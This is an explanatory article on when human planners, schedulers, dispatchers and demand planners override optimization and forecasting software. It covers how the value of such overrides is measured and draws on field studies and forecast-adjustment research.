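# When planners override the optimizer: what schedulers, dispatchers and demand planners know that the model does not

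## What an override is and how its value is measured

Companies and electricity grid operators use software to work out how much stock to order, which machine should take which job, what price to charge and which power station should run next. Most also employ a planner, scheduler, merchant or dispatcher who may change the software's answer. An override occurs when a person changes or rejects that answer. Psychologists have compared human judgment with formulas since the 1950s, and researchers in operations management and economics later studied planners who have a formula but depart from it.

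### From data to recommendation

An optimizer is software that searches for the decision that maximizes or minimizes a stated objective, such as profit or cost, while meeting stated constraints, such as a machine's capacity. It uses data such as costs, stock levels and demand forecasts. Its output, before anyone changes it, is the recommendation. "Recommendation" also covers the output of a forecasting system, which predicts a quantity and leaves the decision to a later step.

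Zalando, a European online fashion retailer, sets prices in this way. It manages prices for around 600,000 products at any given time, according to *High-Frequency Pricing at Scale for E-Commerce* (2026). Forecasting models predict each item's demand and costs under various discounts, and an optimization engine then selects the discount that best serves the business objective. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) describes a weekly cycle in which the forecast covers each product in each country at 15 possible discounts. The objective is profit, given a revenue target. Some constraints express commercial strategy, and others are guardrails, which are fixed limits on how far the software or a person may move a decision. One guardrail caps the change in a price from one week to the next.

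The person's place in this chain varies. At Zalando, the computed price takes effect unless a category manager replaces it. Other firms use a decision support system, which Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca define in *Believing in Analytics* as a tool that makes recommendations to people who can override them. PepsiCo's planners get involved earlier. *PepsiCo Deploys AI-Driven Pricing and Promotion Optimization at Scale* (2026) describes how they inspect the demand forecasts, modify constraints, simulate the financial consequences of an override and run the optimizer again after a retailer has commented on the plan. Once such a plan is final, it may be hard to say which version was the recommendation.

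Firms often track adherence, the share of recommendations that people carry out unchanged. If a system issues 200 recommendations and the planner changes 30, adherence is 85%. A company can have high adherence even when the recommendations are bad.

### A schedule with one fact missing

Suppose a workshop has ten hours of work to finish today. Machine A costs €40 an hour to run, machine B costs €60, and either can run for up to ten hours. If *a* and *b* are the hours on each machine, the optimizer minimizes 40*a* + 60*b*, subject to *a* + *b* = 10, with *a* and *b* each between 0 and 10. It assigns all ten hours to machine A, for €400.

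The scheduler knows that A's cooling pump is worn and that the machine has lately overheated after about six hours. The model contains no information about the pump. The scheduler therefore gives A six hours and B four, which costs €240 + €240 = €480, or €80 more than the model calculates for its own plan. But under that plan A would have stopped after six hours, and a crew called in at short notice would have finished the last four hours on B at €110 an hour. The total would have been €240 + €440 = €680, so the override saves €200.

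If a mechanic had replaced the pump overnight and nobody had told the scheduler, Machine A would have run for ten hours without trouble, and the same override, made for the same reason, would have lost €80.

A sensible override can therefore turn out badly. If the chance of overheating is *p*, the computed plan costs €400 + €280*p* on average, and the scheduler's plan is cheaper whenever *p* is above 2/7, or about 29%. A scheduler who rightly puts the chance at 50% should override, even though this will lose €80 on the half of such days when there is no overheating.

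The pump is an example of unformalized knowledge, which consists of facts, limits or priorities that a person acts on but that appear nowhere in the model's data, objective or constraints. If someone adds the constraint *a* ≤ 6, the optimizer returns the scheduler's plan by itself. But someone must also delete the constraint once the mechanic has done the repair, or the software will go on making the €80 mistake every day.

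### Four sources of overrides

Defenders of overrides usually argue that a person may know something about the case that the model does not. In the classic example, from the psychologist Paul Meehl's *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), a formula predicts with high probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. Someone who knows that the professor has just broken a leg should disregard the formula. Economists call such knowledge private information, and *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override* (2020) gives it as the reason why most firms still let managers override their software.

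The broken leg is an unusually clear case because it is too rare for anyone to have put it in the formula, and its effect on the evening is beyond doubt. A planner's hunch that a competitor looks weak this month is neither that rare nor that certain in its effect. Meehl did not mean the example as a general defense of human judgment. His book reviewed 20 forecasting studies and found that formulas did better than people, and *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a review of that work, concluded that the finding had stood up extremely well.

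Another kind of override occurs when the objective is wrong or incomplete. The person may know nothing special about the case and simply see that the software is optimizing the wrong thing. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca recall unsupervised pricing programs that automatically tracked competitors' prices. One priced a textbook at $23 million. Another set thousands of products at £0.01 and cost small vendors up to £100,000. A clerk checking the prices would have stopped both. Subtler gaps are more common, as when the objective counts this week's profit but a manager is also considering a customer's goodwill next year.

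A person can also override because of a mistaken belief or a bias, such as overconfidence. One such bias is algorithm aversion, the tendency to prefer a human forecaster to a more accurate algorithm, especially after seeing the algorithm make a mistake. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named it in *Algorithm Aversion*. In the first of their five studies, 361 participants acted as business school admissions officers and forecast how well applicants would do. Some first watched a statistical model make 15 forecasts and saw the true results. All then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine a bonus of up to $10. Participants who had watched the model were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human forecasts.

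That experiment does not settle what a refusal means in a factory or a control room. The model and the participants had the same information about each applicant, so no participant could know a decisive fact that the model lacked. A planner often does. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) add in *Algorithm appreciation* that the paper reporting the experiment concerns the effect of seeing an algorithm err, although others have cited it as evidence of how often people use algorithms in general.

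The last source is the person's own convenience or incentives. Zalando's category managers always propose one discount for a product across all countries, which suits some markets badly but saves the managers a lot of work. *FVA* (Gilliland, 2013) describes the mattress maker Tempur-Pedic, where salespeople had to adjust every statistical forecast, so they made frivolous changes. Eric Wilson, a manager there, dropped the requirement and challenged them to "beat the nerd in the corner", meaning the computer's forecast, and the frivolous changes declined.

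Overrides from these sources look the same in the log. An entry that moves four hours of work from machine A to machine B is identical whether the scheduler had heard about the pump, distrusted the software or wanted to keep both crews busy. Some companies therefore require the person to explain each override with a label called a reason code. But the person chooses the label, and few people will choose one that means they made the change to save themselves work.

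### The outcome nobody observes

The value of an override is the outcome under the person's decision minus the outcome under the recommendation (for costs, the subtraction is reversed). Only the first outcome happens. The second is the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened if the person had followed the recommendation. When the scheduler stops machine A after six hours, nobody learns whether it would have overheated in the seventh. The workshop spent €480 against a plan of €400, so a manager who looks only at the accounts will conclude that the scheduler costs the workshop €80 a day.

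Comparing the cases that people overrode with the cases they left alone can mislead, because people do not choose cases at random. Suppose a planner changes the forecasts of 100 products out of 1,000, mostly new items and items on promotion. The average error is 30% on those 100 and 15% on the rest, so the planner appears to double the error. But if the system alone would have missed by 40% on the same 100 products, the planner removed a quarter of the error. Similarly, a planner who adjusts only easy items will look good even if the changes do not help. *SPORD* (2026), a proposal for planning supply networks, makes the general point that supply chain data "suffers from severe selection bias".

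Overrides also alter later recommendations. If a manager cuts a price, the sales records show demand at the lower price, and the algorithm updates itself using those records. CRA's *Human-in-the-loop dynamic pricing* (2026), a summary of research by the economist Maxime Cohen and co-authors, stresses this effect. A company that judges overrides against the algorithm is therefore using a benchmark that those overrides have partly shaped.

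Researchers and companies use four designs to get around the missing outcome.

### Scoring both forecasts afterwards

An override's value is easiest to measure in forecasting, because demand does not usually depend on the forecast. Suppose the system forecasts sales of 100 units, the planner changes this to 130, and customers buy 120. The system's forecast is off by 20 units and the planner's by 10, so the override reduces the error by 10 units, from 16.7% of actual sales to 8.3%.

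This reduction is forecast value added. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, use the term for the accuracy gained by judgmental changes to a statistical forecast. Gilliland applies it to any step in the process, software included. The calculation needs the statistical forecast, the final forecast and the actual value for each item in each period, so 100 items over 52 weeks give 5,200 records. Gilliland adds a naïve forecast, which simply repeats the last observed value, as a placebo. An illustrative report looks like this, with the average error as a percentage of actual sales:

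| Step | Average error | Gain over naïve forecast | Gain over statistical forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naïve forecast | 50% | | |
| Statistical forecast | 40% | 10 points | |
| Final forecast after override | 42% | 8 points | −2 points |

Someone who compared only the first and last rows would credit the whole process with 8 points and miss that the override took 2 away. An average can also hide a group of items that behaves quite differently. For this reason, analysts at the consumer goods company Newell Rubbermaid, where overrides made forecasts 2 points worse on average, also plotted the spread of results across items. Gilliland also warns that small differences may be due to chance.

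Doherty (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of the Assumptions of Forecast Value Added*, takes that last point much further. A planner may raise a forecast because of a new slogan, demand may rise for another reason, and the calculation still credits the planner. Doherty concludes that the method records only "lucky/unlucky tweaks". This is right for a single override, but over hundreds of overrides luck tends to even out, and a planner who keeps beating the system probably knows something the system does not. The score does not show which piece of knowledge improved the forecasts, and a company needs to identify it to build that knowledge into the model. Doherty works for Lokad, a vendor of forecasting software, and argues for automating forecasts.

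Doherty's other complaint, that the method measures accuracy and not money, is stronger. Suppose the shop in the earlier example stocks the forecast quantity, earns €5 on each unit sold and loses €12 on each unit left over. With the planner's forecast of 130, it sells 120 units and earns €600 − €120 = €480. With the original forecast of 100, it would have sold every unit and earned €500. The override therefore halved the forecast error but reduced earnings by €20.

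The stocking decision can also distort the comparison between the two forecasts. If the shop had followed the system and stocked 100 units, it would have recorded sales of 100, because the other 20 customers would have found an empty shelf. The system's forecast would have looked perfect and the planner's 30 units too high. Sales can be used in place of demand only when the item did not sell out.

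### Simulation

A company can instead simulate the past twice, once with the recommendation and once with the override, and compare the costs. Xu, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does an Added Planning Capability Create Operational Value?*, apply this method to added pieces of planning software, using public retail sales data. In each simulated period, the program places an order using only the information available at that point, then reveals demand and updates stock and backlog. Only the element under test changes between runs.

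Replay is good at showing when a change gets undeserved credit. A combined planning policy had lower average costs than the reference in all three datasets, though in one of them the uncertainty range included no gain. One part of the policy, a limit on how far an order could move from the previous one, changed only 15 of 681 plans and brought no average benefit. Another addition, planning several periods ahead, helped in several settings with long delivery times but raised costs by 7.6% in one where capacity was tight. The same comparison would work with a planner's change in place of the software's, but it would still rest on assumed costs. The researchers counted a unit of backlog as five times as costly as a unit in stock, and their weights are not any company's actual costs.

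Simulation has a worse defect when it is used to judge people. If the simulator's builders left out the same facts as the optimizer's builders, it will mark every override based on those facts as a mistake. In a replay of the workshop that leaves out the worn pump, for example, the scheduler loses €80 every time. SPORD's proposal calls a transparent simulation of the supply chain's physics and business rules a "verifiable ground truth" for any recommendation, but the simulation can be a ground truth only for the rules it contains.

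*Tradeoff-Aware Territory Design* (2026), on software that assigns business customers to salespeople, reports such a gap from real use. The optimizer improved on the old plans by more in a replay of past planning than in production, where experts edited its plan before the company adopted it. The experts accepted somewhat lower measured compliance with the planning rules so they could apply local business judgment that the optimizer did not capture. The gap shows how much the edits lowered the measured results, but not how much they benefited the business.

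### Blocking overrides at random

The cleanest way to estimate the average value of an override is to let people propose overrides as usual, carry out a random subset, and compare the results with those of the rest. Both groups contain only cases that someone wanted to change, which removes the selection problem. Huelden and colleagues did this at Zalando, where the managers did not know that the company was blocking some of their prices and so could not adjust their behavior. They randomized whole groups of similar products because a lower price on one pair of boots takes sales from similar pairs.

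An average gain can still hide overrides that lose money. If half of the overrides gain €10 each and the other half lose €6, the average gain is €2, and the company may keep allowing both kinds when it should treat them differently. To find this out, it has to decide before the experiment how to sort the overrides. The experiment also doesn't show why the good overrides were good. Zalando's experiments ran for about two weeks each, too short to show much about how overrides affect what the algorithm later learns. Some overrides can't be tested this way at all, because nobody would randomly block a dispatcher from preventing a power line overload.

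### Comparison with a cheapest-first list

Grid operators can measure overrides differently, by comparing them with the cheapest available offers. At any moment, power stations and batteries offer to change their output at stated prices, and the operator can rank these offers from cheapest to most expensive. Suppose the grid needs 100 megawatt-hours. Station A offers 60 at £70 per megawatt-hour, battery B offers 40 at £80 and station C offers 50 at £95. The cheapest choice is A and B. If the engineers take 60 from A and 40 from C instead, they have skipped 40 of the 100 megawatt-hours in the cheapest choice and paid £600 more.

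NESO, the operator of Great Britain's electricity system, publishes such a comparison for every five-minute period and calls the share passed over the skip rate. The hard part is deciding which offers belong on the list. NESO's *Skip Rate Methodology & Implementation guide* (2024) starts with a list based on price alone, then removes in five stages the units that the engineers could not have used in practice. The first stage removes offers from wind farms. Later stages remove plants that need too much notice, units whose extra output would overload a part of the network already near its limit, and actions that would undo an earlier instruction. If battery B sits behind an overloaded line, it leaves the list, station C becomes the cheapest option left, and the skip rate in the example falls from 40% to zero, even though the engineers made the same decision.

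Each stage adds to the benchmark something the control room already knew. A decision made for a good reason that no stage covers still counts as a skip, as does a mistake, and the figure does not separate the two. The method also does not estimate what would have happened on the grid if the engineers had followed the list. Outsiders can check only part of the method, because NESO does not publish the network flows and limits behind the second stage.

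## Factory schedulers who rework the computed schedule

NESO builds its benchmark from facts that engineers can list in advance. In the early 1980s, researchers who wanted a computer to schedule a factory found that many such facts had never been entered into a computer, and the scheduler spent most of the day collecting them.

Scheduling theory at the time dealt mainly with sequencing. Theorists assumed a fixed set of jobs and machines and looked for the order of work that minimized some measure, such as the number of late jobs. Ten jobs that each pass through the same five machines can run in about 10³² ways, and a real factory has many more jobs.

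### The turbine blade plant

Mark Fox, Stephen Smith and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University built a scheduling program called ISIS and tried it on a plant that made steam turbine blades. Fox, Allen and colleagues (1983) report in *ISIS* that the plant made thousands of styles of blade and that the area they studied had 100 to 200 orders in progress at any time. Some orders replaced blades that had failed in service and had to ship as soon as possible, while others were for new turbines due up to three years later. Each blade needed ten or more operations, and for some styles the plant could choose between several routes.

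The scheduler sent each draft schedule to people in every department, and any of them could reply with information that changed it. Fox and colleagues report that the scheduler spent 10% to 20% of the time scheduling and the rest finding out from colleagues what else should constrain an order, such as whether a tool was free or which operators were available. These figures describe one plant and are probably estimates, since Fox and colleagues do not explain how they measured them.

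Larco, Fransoo and Wiers (2018), in *Scheduling the scheduling task*, collected detailed time data on seven schedulers over nineteen eight-hour shifts and found that most of their activities were responses to something external. Larco Martinelli, Fransoo and colleagues (2020) shadowed schedulers at a Fortune 500 company for *The scheduler's balancing act of sensing and reacting*, which treats timely responses to requests and disruptions as central to the job. In *Organizational, systems and human issues in production planning, scheduling and control*, MacCarthy (2006) describes a study by Jackson and colleagues of schedulers in several industries, who spent little time generating schedules. In most cases a computer system had already generated the schedule, and the scheduler's work was to get it carried out.

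With ISIS, Fox and colleagues tried to put the constraints the scheduler collected into a program. They sorted them into five groups. Organizational goals include due dates and stock limits. Physical limits include the length of a milling machine's bed, which rules out some blades. The third group covers what must happen before an operation can start, and the fourth covers which machines and tools other orders have reserved. The last group consists of preferences, such as a floor supervisor's wish to use one machine instead of another. The supervisor may have good reasons of cost or quality, but nobody has the figures to work out what the difference is worth.

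Fox and Smith (1984) call finding and satisfying such constraints the crux of scheduling. The constraints also conflict, and Fox explains in *Constraint Guided Scheduling*, a short history of ISIS and its successors, that there may be no schedule that satisfies them all, so the program has to choose which ones to relax. ISIS gave each constraint a weight and scored each choice from 0 (not allowed) through 1 (indifferent) to 2 (strongly favored). It built an order's schedule step by step, kept only the best-rated partial schedules at each step, and accepted a complete one if its weighted average was above 1. Suppose a schedule delivers slightly late, which scores 0.8 with a weight of 3, but uses the supervisor's favorite machine, which scores 2 with a weight of 1. The average is (2.4 + 2) / 4 = 1.1, so ISIS accepts it.

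Users could also override ISIS by reserving a machine for a job by hand. The program would then cancel any older reservation that clashed and list the constraints that the change satisfied or violated.

Fox and colleagues tested several versions of ISIS on 85 representative orders covering two years. The first version delivered 68 of them late and took 903 days to finish them all. It could not predict early enough that work would pile up at the final straightening machine. The best version, which estimated the plant's capacity before scheduling in detail, delivered 14 late and took 566 days. Fox and colleagues did not give the human scheduler the same 85 orders, so the test shows that a program could use much of what the scheduler knew, but not whether the program or the scheduler would have made the better schedule.

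### Two six-month studies on the factory floor

Kenneth McKay, Frank Safayeni and John Buzacott started by studying the people who do the scheduling. In *Job-Shop Scheduling Theory* (1988) they used a preliminary field study to argue that job-shop scheduling theory applies only to basically static situations. McKay then carried out two six-month field studies, one of them at a factory that made printed circuit boards. The three compared formal and informal practice in that industry in *'Common sense' realities of planning and scheduling in printed circuit board production* (1995). Wiers and McKay (2006) review this work and much of what followed in *The human factor in planning and scheduling*.

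A computed sequence normally counts as feasible if each machine is capable of its assigned work and available to do it, operations follow the required order, and no job starts before it has arrived. Schedulers often reject sequences that meet all four conditions. Wiers and McKay trace this to modeling assumptions that researchers seldom mention. In these models, Monday is like any other day, all shifts are alike, jobs do not harm the machines, and a machine's condition does not affect the job.

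If the optimizer treats a machine that came back from repair this morning as simply available, it may give that machine the most urgent order in the factory. A cautious scheduler will first run a low-cost job that nobody is waiting for, to see whether the repair has worked.

The scheduler at the circuit board factory used more than a hundred rules of thumb to anticipate trouble and take precautions. He or she also kept several schedules at once: a political one for everyone to see, a realistic one, an idealistic one, and an optimistic one that went to the production line by word of mouth. Wiers and McKay report multiple schedules in every factory they have worked with. A company that compared the computer's plan with the published schedule would therefore not learn what the scheduler had really decided.

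McKay also analyzed the extra information that schedulers used where the models fell short. Much of it could in principle be programmed, but about 30% would be difficult or illegal to include. One scheduling decision depended on a crew's attitude during training. This mattered for only one job, on one shift of one day, but it determined the job's place in the schedule. In another case, the scheduler kept critical jobs away from a worker with an alcohol problem. A programmer could code that as a rule, but the rule might expose the company to a lawsuit.

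### What it would cost to put the knowledge in the model

The 30% figure comes from one case study and is a share of items of information, not weighted by importance. How hard it is to enter a fact depends largely on how long it stays true, who would object to writing it down, and how sure people are of it.

Temporary facts, such as the crew's attitude or the worn pump in the earlier example, are usually simple to state but seldom worth adding to the software. Suppose an analyst charges €1,000 to add a new type of constraint, and the scheduler, at €40 an hour, needs five minutes to move the job by hand. Each use of the constraint saves about €3.30, so it has to apply some 300 times to pay for itself. Breakdowns happen often enough to justify a field for "machine unavailable until", but a crew's bad mood probably does not. Temporary facts also go out of date. Wiers and McKay describe factories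 where plans for the immediate future may change every half hour, and the objectives and constraints almost as often.

A standing limit that nobody has entered is a much better candidate for adding to the model. The milling machine's bed stays the same length, so someone can measure it once. After that, the scheduler no longer has to move long blades off that machine. Most of the work is finding such limits, because schedulers may not think to mention one until the software produces a schedule that violates it. Preferences are harder to handle. ISIS could record that a supervisor preferred one machine, and how strongly, even when nobody could say what the preference was worth. But a recorded preference, like the six-hour limit on the machine with the worn pump, can stay in the system after the reason for it is gone.

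Informal promises and priorities are easy to program into a scheduling model, a customer promise as a date and a priority as a weight, but the company has to agree on them first. Fox and colleagues point out that the materials and marketing departments might give the same order different due dates. They responded by starting to model who in the company had authority over whom. A scheduler who shows others one schedule and works from another can put off settling such conflicts, and can also rely on the bargaining and favors that, according to MacCarthy, schedulers' personal networks make possible. Some of those arrangements would probably end if they were recorded where everyone could read them.

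A scheduler can predict only that a supplier will probably deliver late again, or that a repaired machine may fail. Planners can allow for this crudely by never loading a machine fully or by keeping a fallback schedule ready, two practices that MacCarthy describes. But spare capacity is wasted on days when nothing goes wrong. A more precise allowance requires estimating the probability of trouble from records. If the scheduler never puts urgent jobs on a newly repaired machine, the records will not show what would have happened to them there. Software can learn the scheduler's habits from past changes, but it will copy the needless precautions along with the useful ones. The value of such predictions also varies between factories because, as Aytug, Lawley and colleagues (2003) note in a review of production under uncertainty, some plants face little uncertainty and others something close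 to chaos.

Schedulers also change the constraints. The scheduler at the circuit board factory tried to influence capacity, customer demand and machine setups. Drawing on consulting work in Australasia, Victor Portougal and David Robb argue in *Production Scheduling Theory* (2000) that capacity is seldom fixed, because managers often negotiate for enough to make scheduling fairly easy. Even a model that had all of a scheduler's current information would miss an extra shift that the scheduler arranged later.

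### Whether the reworked schedules were better

The field studies are good evidence of what schedulers know, but much weaker evidence that their changes improved the schedules. This weakness matters most when a scheduler changes a plan that could have worked. Wiers and McKay distinguish such plans, which schedulers reject because they look like a poor use of the factory, from plans that cannot work. If the software puts a blade on a machine that is too short for it, anyone can check the scheduler's objection by measuring. If the scheduler thinks another order of jobs would go better, someone has to estimate how the computed order would have turned out, and the field researchers seldom did.

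A knowledgeable scheduler may still produce mediocre schedules. At the turbine blade plant, Fox and colleagues thought schedulers faced so many constraints that their plans had long waiting times, late orders and underused machines. An optimizer with the same facts might well have done better.

In a 1996 study, which he and McKay summarize, Vincent Wiers built a quantitative model of four production schedulers at a truck manufacturer. It related their actions and the disturbances they faced to the performance of their production units. Schedulers in charge of equal units behaved quite differently. Some of their actions helped in the short term but did harm later, as might happen when someone interrupts a long run to rush one order and has to set up the machine again afterwards. A good schedule did not guarantee good performance.

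The differences between the four schedulers suggest that habit explains some of what schedulers do, since equal units should call for broadly similar decisions. However, four people are a small sample, and each unit may have had temporary conditions that the model did not record. Wiers concluded that it is very difficult to build a reliable quantitative model of scheduling, which makes it hard to credit the schedulers with good results or blame them for bad ones.

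Jan Fransoo and Wiers give the strongest reason to doubt that planners override a system only because its model is missing facts. *An empirical investigation of the neglect of MRP information by production planners* (2008) compares planners' decisions with the proposals of material requirements planning (MRP) software, which works backward from the products a factory has to deliver to calculate which parts it must make or buy, and when. Fransoo and Wiers chose a setting in which the system's model represented reality adequately. The planners still systematically and largely neglected its proposals, and did so more when the planning problem was more complex.

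This is awkward for the argument that planners' private information justifies overrides. If the model is adequate, planners should have little to add, and a computer's advantage in calculation should be greatest on a complex problem. But an adequate model may still leave something out, especially when the problem is complex. Because the comparison measures adherence, it also cannot show whether the planners' decisions cost more than the system's would have.

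Lack of trust may explain part of the neglect. Wiers and McKay cite experiments by Muir and Moray in which operators used automation to run a simulated industrial process. Any sign of incompetence in the automation reduced their trust, even when it did not affect the overall result. This resembles what Dietvorst and colleagues found with their forecasting model. At one factory that Wiers and McKay mention, the schedulers began each day by deleting the computer's plan and making a new one by hand.

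Some indirect evidence favors the schedulers. MacCarthy cites a 1994 survey of 30 companies by Kenworthy and colleagues, who found that sophisticated software might not be necessary for best practice and that the main criterion was skilled production control staff. But well-run companies may be better at hiring, so the survey does not show that the staff caused the good practice. In 1989 Penelope Sanderson reviewed 25 years of research on human schedulers, including many laboratory contests between people and scheduling techniques. Few of the studies had been repeated or could be generalized. Sanderson thought it no longer mattered whether people or algorithms were better, because they had different strengths that a factory could combine.

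McKay and Wiers tried such a combination over nine years at one plant. They built scheduling software around the scheduler's own vocabulary and how the scheduler divided up the problem, visited every week or two, and changed the programs as the plant changed. The scheduler could leave many decisions to the software or make them one at a time, and could edit any result by hand. The scheduler came to trust the system, but a manager two levels up did not and kept challenging its plans, so the software also needed special reports showing the basis for them. This is the clearest case in their review of a scheduler's knowledge being built into a model, and it took regular visits throughout the study.

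Schedulers in some factories have much less need to change the computed plan. Wiers and McKay say that process plants, highly automated work cells and some assembly lines come reasonably close to running it unchanged, because conditions there stay stable for as long as the plan has to hold. In *A framework decision support in production scheduling tasks* (1997), Wiers and Tjerk van der Schaaf likewise argue that the right division of work between scheduler and software depends on the type of production unit. Portougal and Robb point to plants where the order of jobs within the planning period seldom matters, because a job takes less time to make than the period covers. Reordering jobs in such a plant usually does little good or harm.

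## Demand planners who adjust statistical forecasts

Demand planners change the sales forecast from which the software calculates a plan, whereas factory schedulers change the plan itself. If both the original and adjusted forecasts are kept, researchers can compare them with actual sales, and they have evaluated tens of thousands of overrides this way.

### The monthly routine

At a typical manufacturer, software forecasts sales of every stock keeping unit (SKU), which is one product in one size and package, at the start of each month. It usually applies a simple method such as exponential smoothing, which moves the last forecast part of the way toward the latest sales figure. If the forecast was 1,000 packs, customers bought 1,200 and the method closes a fifth of the gap, the next forecast is 1,040. The calculation uses only the SKU's own past sales, so a promotion planned for next month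 does not affect the forecast.

People from marketing, sales, production and logistics then meet to review the forecasts for the main products and agree on final figures. They bring promotion plans, weather forecasts, stock reports and news from customers. At one pharmaceutical company, 17 such meetings a month took up about 80 hours of managers' time, as Fildes and Goodwin (2007) report in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*.

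The final forecast goes into the ordering and production calculation. In the simplest version, the order equals the forecast plus a reserve, called safety stock, minus the stock on hand. With a forecast of 1,040 packs, a reserve of 200 and 300 in the warehouse, the company orders 940. If the planner expects a promotion to work and raises the forecast to 1,500, the order becomes 1,400. The software treats the 1,500 as fixed and calculates materials and machine time from it. If the promotion fails and customers buy 1,040 packs, the company ends the month with 660 in stock instead of 200.

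### Four companies and 66,000 forecasts

*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009), the best-known study of how planners adjust statistical forecasts, examined more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies. Adjustments improved accuracy on average in three of them. Larger adjustments tended to help more, while smaller ones often made forecasts worse. Planners were much less likely to improve a forecast by raising it than by lowering it.

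*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), the working paper that preceded the article, gives the detailed figures. The companies, all based in Britain, were a pharmaceutical firm, a food manufacturer, a maker of household cleaning products and a national retailer. For each SKU and period, the researchers recorded the software's forecast, the final forecast and actual sales, which gave them 66,068 complete records on 1,536 SKUs. They left out SKUs with very low sales.

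Planners at the food company changed 92% of the software's forecasts, compared with 63% at the pharmaceutical firm and 61% at the cleaning products maker. The retailer's planners changed only 14% in one product group and 8% in another, because four people were responsible for over 26,000 forecasts a week. Since the retailer supplied most of the records, planners changed only 19% of the forecasts in the whole data set.

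Fildes and colleagues measured error as a percentage of actual sales, ignoring whether the forecast was too high or too low. They reported the mean, after trimming the most extreme values, and the median:

| Planners' change | Number | Mean error, before → after | Median error, before → after | Changes in the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, raised | 4,013 | 29.1% → 39.6% | 20.2% → 17.6% | 34% |
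| Manufacturers, lowered | 3,392 | 46.9% → 26.6% | 20.7% → 15.7% | 28% |
| Retailer, raised | 3,049 | 32.1% → 64.9% | 21.2% → 43.2% | 51% |
| Retailer, lowered | 2,409 | 40.9% → 28.5% | 25.0% → 20.9% | 21% |

At the manufacturers, raising a forecast increased the mean error but reduced the median error. This can happen when most increases help a little and a few make the error much larger. If four increases each cut the error from 20% to 15% and a fifth raises it from 20% to 120%, the median falls to 15% while the mean rises to 36%.

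The three manufacturers' planners reduced the mean error by 3.6 percentage points across all their adjustments, increases and decreases together. Fildes and Goodwin add that if these companies had allowed only decreases, the adjustments would have improved the error by over 20 points. That figure matches the average gain on the decreases alone. Averaged over all 7,405 forecasts that the planners changed, the gain from banning increases is about 9 points, still more than double what they achieved.

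### Why increases do worse

An override helps only if actual sales are closer to the planner's figure than to the software's. Suppose the software forecasts 100 units and the planner raises this to 130. The change helps if customers buy more than 115, the halfway point. If they buy 110, the planner was right to raise the forecast but raised it too much, and the error doubles from 10 units to 20. If they buy 95, the planner moved the forecast the wrong way, and the error grows from 5 units to 35.

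When the manufacturers' planners raised a forecast, about a third of the changes went the right way but stopped short of actual sales, which always makes a forecast more accurate. Another third overshot actual sales, and the rest went the wrong way. When the planners lowered a forecast, nearly half of the changes stopped short and only 28% went the wrong way.

Fildes and colleagues considered whether the wrong-way increases were just early, as when a promotion starts to work a month later than expected. If so, an increase in the following month should usually have been right. But when planners followed a wrong-way change with an increase, that increase was also wrong 43% of the time.

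Fildes and Goodwin attribute the excess to optimism, both the ordinary human kind and the enthusiasm of colleagues in sales and marketing. An experiment suggests that the workplace matters more than ordinary optimism. In *Information use in supply chain forecasting* (Fildes, Goodwin and Onkal, 2015), participants adjusted software forecasts for a coming promotion in a system like those companies use. They had no marketing budget to defend and no sales manager present, and they consistently underestimated the promotion's effect. The comparison is loose, since company planners also raise forecasts when there is no promotion, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people naturally expect too much.

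The gap between increases and decreases is probably exaggerated, for two reasons. A forecast that is too low can be wrong by at most 100% of sales, while one that is too high can be wrong by 300% or more, so a bad increase affects the mean more than a bad decrease. Also, low stock holds down recorded sales, as in the earlier shop example, so a planner who lowers a forecast may look right only because the company then made less. Some planners lower forecasts because the factory cannot deliver, and forecasters in an earlier survey by Fildes and Goodwin named supply limitations as an important reason for adjusting. The manufacturers' decreases still helped more than their increases when measured by the median, which is much less sensitive to the first problem.

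### Why small changes do worse

Small adjustments were less likely than large ones to go in the right direction. Fildes and colleagues split the adjustments at the median size, separately for increases and decreases at each company. At the manufacturers, 74% of large increases went the right way, compared with 55% of small ones. For decreases, the figures were 79% and 63%. Only 36% of the retailer's small increases went the right way.

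Fildes and Goodwin think planners need courage to make a large change, because senior managers will notice if it goes wrong. A planner who doubles a forecast therefore usually has a specific reason, such as a confirmed order. Small changes often come from people hedging on doubtful information or showing that they have done their job. A consultant told Fildes and Goodwin that people in review meetings tend to adjust more of the forecasts that come up early, and accept later ones unchanged as they tire.

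Planners also react to random movements in sales. They can nearly always come up with an explanation for the latest rise or fall. In the meetings that Fildes and Goodwin observed, people studied recent movements closely and often ignored older data. Some companies fitted their statistical methods to only the last six months of sales, too short a period for the software to find a seasonal pattern.

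A large adjustment does not guarantee good information, however. Fildes, Goodwin and Onkal describe a study by Trapero and colleagues at a household products manufacturer, where planners' large adjustments for promotions greatly reduced forecast accuracy. The planners knew promotions were coming but misjudged their effect on sales.

Some of the gains from overrides also come from weak software. The companies used simple methods that they had not tuned. At the retailer, the naïve forecast was more accurate than either the software or the planners. A planner who corrects such a system may be adding no private information, and better software could make the correction unnecessary. Fildes and colleagues found that adjustments in the same direction as the latest movement in sales reduced the median error by 6 to 12 points, while adjustments in the opposite direction made little difference, possibly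 because the software was slow to follow real shifts in demand.

### Forecasts that were really stock levels

When the retailer's planners raised a forecast, they doubled the mean error, and 83% of their increases were too large or in the wrong direction. Fildes and Goodwin learned why by talking to the planners, who were often estimating how much stock the shops needed to avoid running out and calling that a forecast. If the software forecast 500 units, a planner might enter 550 because that quantity would cover all but the highest demand.

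For such a planner, selling 500 units after entering 550 is a success, but the error measure counts it as a 10% error. The measure is therefore weak evidence of whether the retailer's overrides were good decisions. The practice was still risky, because nobody had worked out what chance of running out was acceptable, given the cost of holding stock and of disappointing customers, and because another manager could easily read 550 as expected sales. If the ordering calculation then added its own reserve of 50, the company would stock 600 and pay for the same protection twice.

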